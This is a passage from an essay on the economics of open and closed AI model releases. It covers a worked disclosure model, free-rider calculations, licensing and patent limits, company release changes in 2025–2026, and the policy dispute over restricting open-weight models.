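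The same essay explained that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue. That reason applied less by April 2026, when Meta offered the closed Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid API for developers. Alibaba both releases Qwen models openly and charges customers to run them in its cloud. Its executive Zhou Jingren says others have derived around 180,000 models from Qwen, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*.

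Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate how much these benefits are worth, using data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. By their account, the rest comes later, when a developer learns from what others build and makes a better next model. They infer these later gains from the assumption that companies choose the level of openness that pays best, calculating how large the gains must be to justify that choice. If companies open their models out of pride or habit, the estimate is too high.

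### When disclosure pays: a worked case

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a developer that sells the use of its model to a company making an application. A rival model becomes available later. Openness, η, makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. It also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, because the customer can reuse published tools and settings. The customer's experience with the first model, whose value depends on k, is a reason to stay. The amount of use in the first period is:

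Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Here θ is what the customer earns from each unit of use, w is the developer's fee per unit, and c sets the cost of adapting the model. The customer stays if kQ is at least η.

In one of the paper's examples, θ is 5, c is 1, full openness is 1.5, and the developer can charge a fee of 2.5 or 0.5, but only 0.5 once the rival arrives. Suppose k is 0.2. With full openness and the high fee, use (Q) is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125, and the developer earns 7.81. The customer then leaves, because kQ is only 0.625.

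The developer has to cut openness to 0.33 to keep the customer at the high fee. Use falls to 1.67 and first-period income falls to 4.17, but the customer stays and pays another 3.75 in the second period. The total of 7.92 is slightly more than the developer would earn with full openness. The table gives the developer's total income for three values of k, with the level of openness in brackets.

| Value of experience, k | High fee, customer leaves | High fee, customer stays | Low fee, customer stays |
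|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 (1.5) | 6.79 (0.14) | 5.08 (0.29) |
| 0.20 | 7.81 (1.5) | 7.92 (0.33) | 7.16 (0.82) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 (1.5) | 8.64 (0.45) | 9.00 (1.29) |

The developer earns most from full disclosure when experience is worth little, because keeping the customer would mean giving up too much income now. When experience is worth somewhat more, the developer earns more by holding back. When it is worth more still, the developer does best by charging a low fee and being fairly open, since heavy early use ties the customer to its model.

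This may help explain why open labs release so much. A lab that sells through marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch, has little customer loyalty to protect. But the calculation assumes that the two developers' underlying models are equally good and that disclosure doesn't help the rival build a better one. It therefore applies more to releasing weights and tools than to publishing a training method.

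### Free riders and the common stock of ideas

According to the free-rider argument, closed labs draw on a common stock of published research and contribute nothing to it, so the stock shrinks. The usual reply is that one lab's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, just as everyone else can still run FlashAttention when Google runs it.

The reply is correct about existing techniques, but techniques go out of date, so the published stock keeps its value only if somebody keeps adding to it. A small calculation shows why an open lab might be tempted to stop publishing. Suppose a closed lab doubles its efficiency every year through its own research and keeps all of it secret. Suppose also that four open labs contribute equally to findings that together double efficiency every year, so each lab's findings improve efficiency by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Finally, assume that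 every lab can use published findings immediately.

| What the open labs do | Yearly gain of an open lab | Yearly gain of the closed lab | Yearly growth of the closed lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four publish | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One stops publishing | 2 for that lab, 1.68 for the others | 3.36 | 1.68 over that lab, 2 over the others |
| None publish | 1.19 | 2 | 1.68 |

If only one open lab stops publishing, it can still read the other three labs' papers, so it improves as fast as before while everyone else slows down. If all four stop, each improves by only 19% a year instead of 100%. The closed lab's lead still grows by 68% a year, so general secrecy would protect the open labs very little.

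The calculation leaves out the benefits of publishing, such as recruiting and outside improvements, which may outweigh the temptation. Some of these benefits shrink as more labs become secretive. Suppose ten companies use a lab's technique and each publishes an improvement worth $1 million to that lab, while publishing the technique costs the lab $6 million in lost sales. The lab gains $4 million. If five of the companies keep their improvements secret, the lab loses $1 million and would be better off not publishing the technique. Closed labs can therefore weaken the motive to publish, even though using an idea doesn't use it up.

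Open labs also need continued funding. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open-source software depends mostly on donated labour, whereas training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. Artzi adds that if Chinese labs did train on American models' outputs, closed labs have already paid part of the cost of developing those labs' models. Open and closed labs would then each be benefiting from work the other paid for.

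### Why licences can't make closed labs give back

A lab can set licence conditions only on what it controls. Copyright gives it control over its code and the wording of its papers, but not over the methods the papers describe, because US copyright law explicitly excludes any idea, procedure, process or method of operation. An engineer at a closed lab can read DeepSeek's paper on routing and write a new program that works the same way without taking on any obligation to DeepSeek.

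Some licences require companies to share improvements to code. Under the GPL, the licence Linux uses, a company that distributes a modified program must give the recipients its source code. This requirement doesn't apply to closed labs that run the software on their own servers and sell only the answers, because they don't distribute the program. A stricter version, the AGPL, also covers modified software that people use over a network, but a lab can avoid it by writing its own code from the published description of the technique.

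Model developers rarely ask for improvements in return for releasing their models. DeepSeek has used the permissive MIT licence since R1. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 was more restrictive.

| | MIT licence | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model commercially | Anyone | Anyone, but companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release need Meta's permission |
| Credit | Copies must include the copyright notice and licence | Products must also display "Built with Llama" |
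| Models trained on its outputs | No conditions | If released, their names must begin with "Llama" |
| Banned uses | None | Meta's list, including illegal uses |
| Duty to publish improvements | None | None |

Meta's limit on large companies could keep Google from building a product on Llama's weights, but not from using the techniques in Meta's papers.

A patent can cover a method regardless of how someone writes the code, but patents on model techniques have done little to restrict their use. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer's attention-based design in 2019, yet the whole industry uses transformers, and Google is not known to have sued another AI developer over the patent. Enforcement would be difficult because the owner would have to show that a secret model uses the method, and a large competitor could respond with patents of its own. An open lab also has to file early.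 US law gives inventors a year to file after they publish, but in Europe publication normally rules out a later patent.

Some licences even grant patent rights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use any of the contributors' patents that the release relies on. They lose those rights if they sue someone for patent infringement over the release. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents.

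Patent documents are also a poor guide to what companies use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that US patents frequently mention LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at US companies do mention the Chinese models in their papers, so lawyers may be leaving the names out of patents for legal or political reasons.

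### Releases in both directions

Companies changed their policies in both directions in 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Change |
|---|---|
| Baidu | Gave up its commitment to closed models and released ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Released gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its best models closed |
| Zhipu and Moonshot | Moved from a mixture of open and closed models to more open releases |
| Meta | Closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then released Muse Spark Open in October |
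| Alibaba | Leaned towards closed releases in April 2026, but had released Qwen3.8-Max by August |
| Mistral | Released the weights of its trillion-weight Large 4 in October 2026 |
| Amazon | Released the weights of Ergo in December 2026 |

DeepSeek's example seems to have influenced other Chinese companies. Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said DeepSeek's main contribution was that "it ushered China into an open-source era for large models", according to BestHub's *Why Open‑Source Is the Key to China’s AI Future*.

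US restrictions may have had a similar effect by making Chinese developers less willing to depend on foreign technology. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied public language-model software projects to work on them. Around major US policy decisions such as export controls, copying rose by 0.143 copies a week per project for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase is one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and the timing doesn't prove that the restrictions caused it.

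China's government also favours openness. President Xi Jinping repeated the country's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China called this notable because of recent speculation that Chinese companies wouldn't be able to keep their models open. The government could still change its position if it decides that China's best models are too valuable to share.

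### Weights without explanations

All the releases in the table involve weights, which reveal a model's structure but little about its training. If open labs stopped writing papers, closed labs could still find multi-head latent attention in a released model, but not training methods such as DualPipe or GRPO.

Open labs have stronger commercial reasons to release weights than to publish techniques. Customers want a model they can adapt and run on their own machines, and few need to know how the developer scheduled its training. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) found a similar pattern among makers of computer components. As Linux spread, customers began to expect the source code for the software that connects a component to the operating system, and manufacturers then competed on openness. This pressure applied only to the code that customers needed.

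Recruiting, reputation and the exchange of techniques between labs are stronger motives for publishing papers than for releasing weights. These motives are strong at DeepSeek, where researchers choose about half of their own work. But a new chief executive or an impatient investor could overrule them more easily, because a lab that stopped publishing papers could still call its models open and would probably lose few customers. Open labs are therefore more likely to stop explaining their methods than to stop releasing weights.

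### The dispute over restricting open models

Governments could also limit what open labs release. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models that the US government considered restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Amodei mainly argues that once people have downloaded the weights, a developer can't withdraw the model, update its safeguards or stop its misuse.

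On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter defending open models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google added their names within days. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", though the company wanted a national framework for testing new models. Anthropic didn't sign, but three days after the letter Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, and US measures to slow China's AI development.

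Critics see self-interest in these warnings. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others say that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Masnick thinks Anthropic's proposals would remove everything that makes open models useful. The companies do have a financial interest, since a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge. Supporters of open models have interests too. Artzi notes that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. He also says that academics, including himself, need open models for their research. Regardless of these interests, Amodei is right that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

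Restrictions on Chinese weights could reduce the competition closed labs face more than their supply of techniques. If the United States barred its companies from using these weights, OpenAI and Anthropic would face fewer cheap alternatives at home, and their engineers could still read DeepSeek's papers. They would lose the papers only if Chinese labs responded by publishing less, or if a wider rule also covered research. American universities and open labs would be worse off immediately, because they need the weights for experiments.
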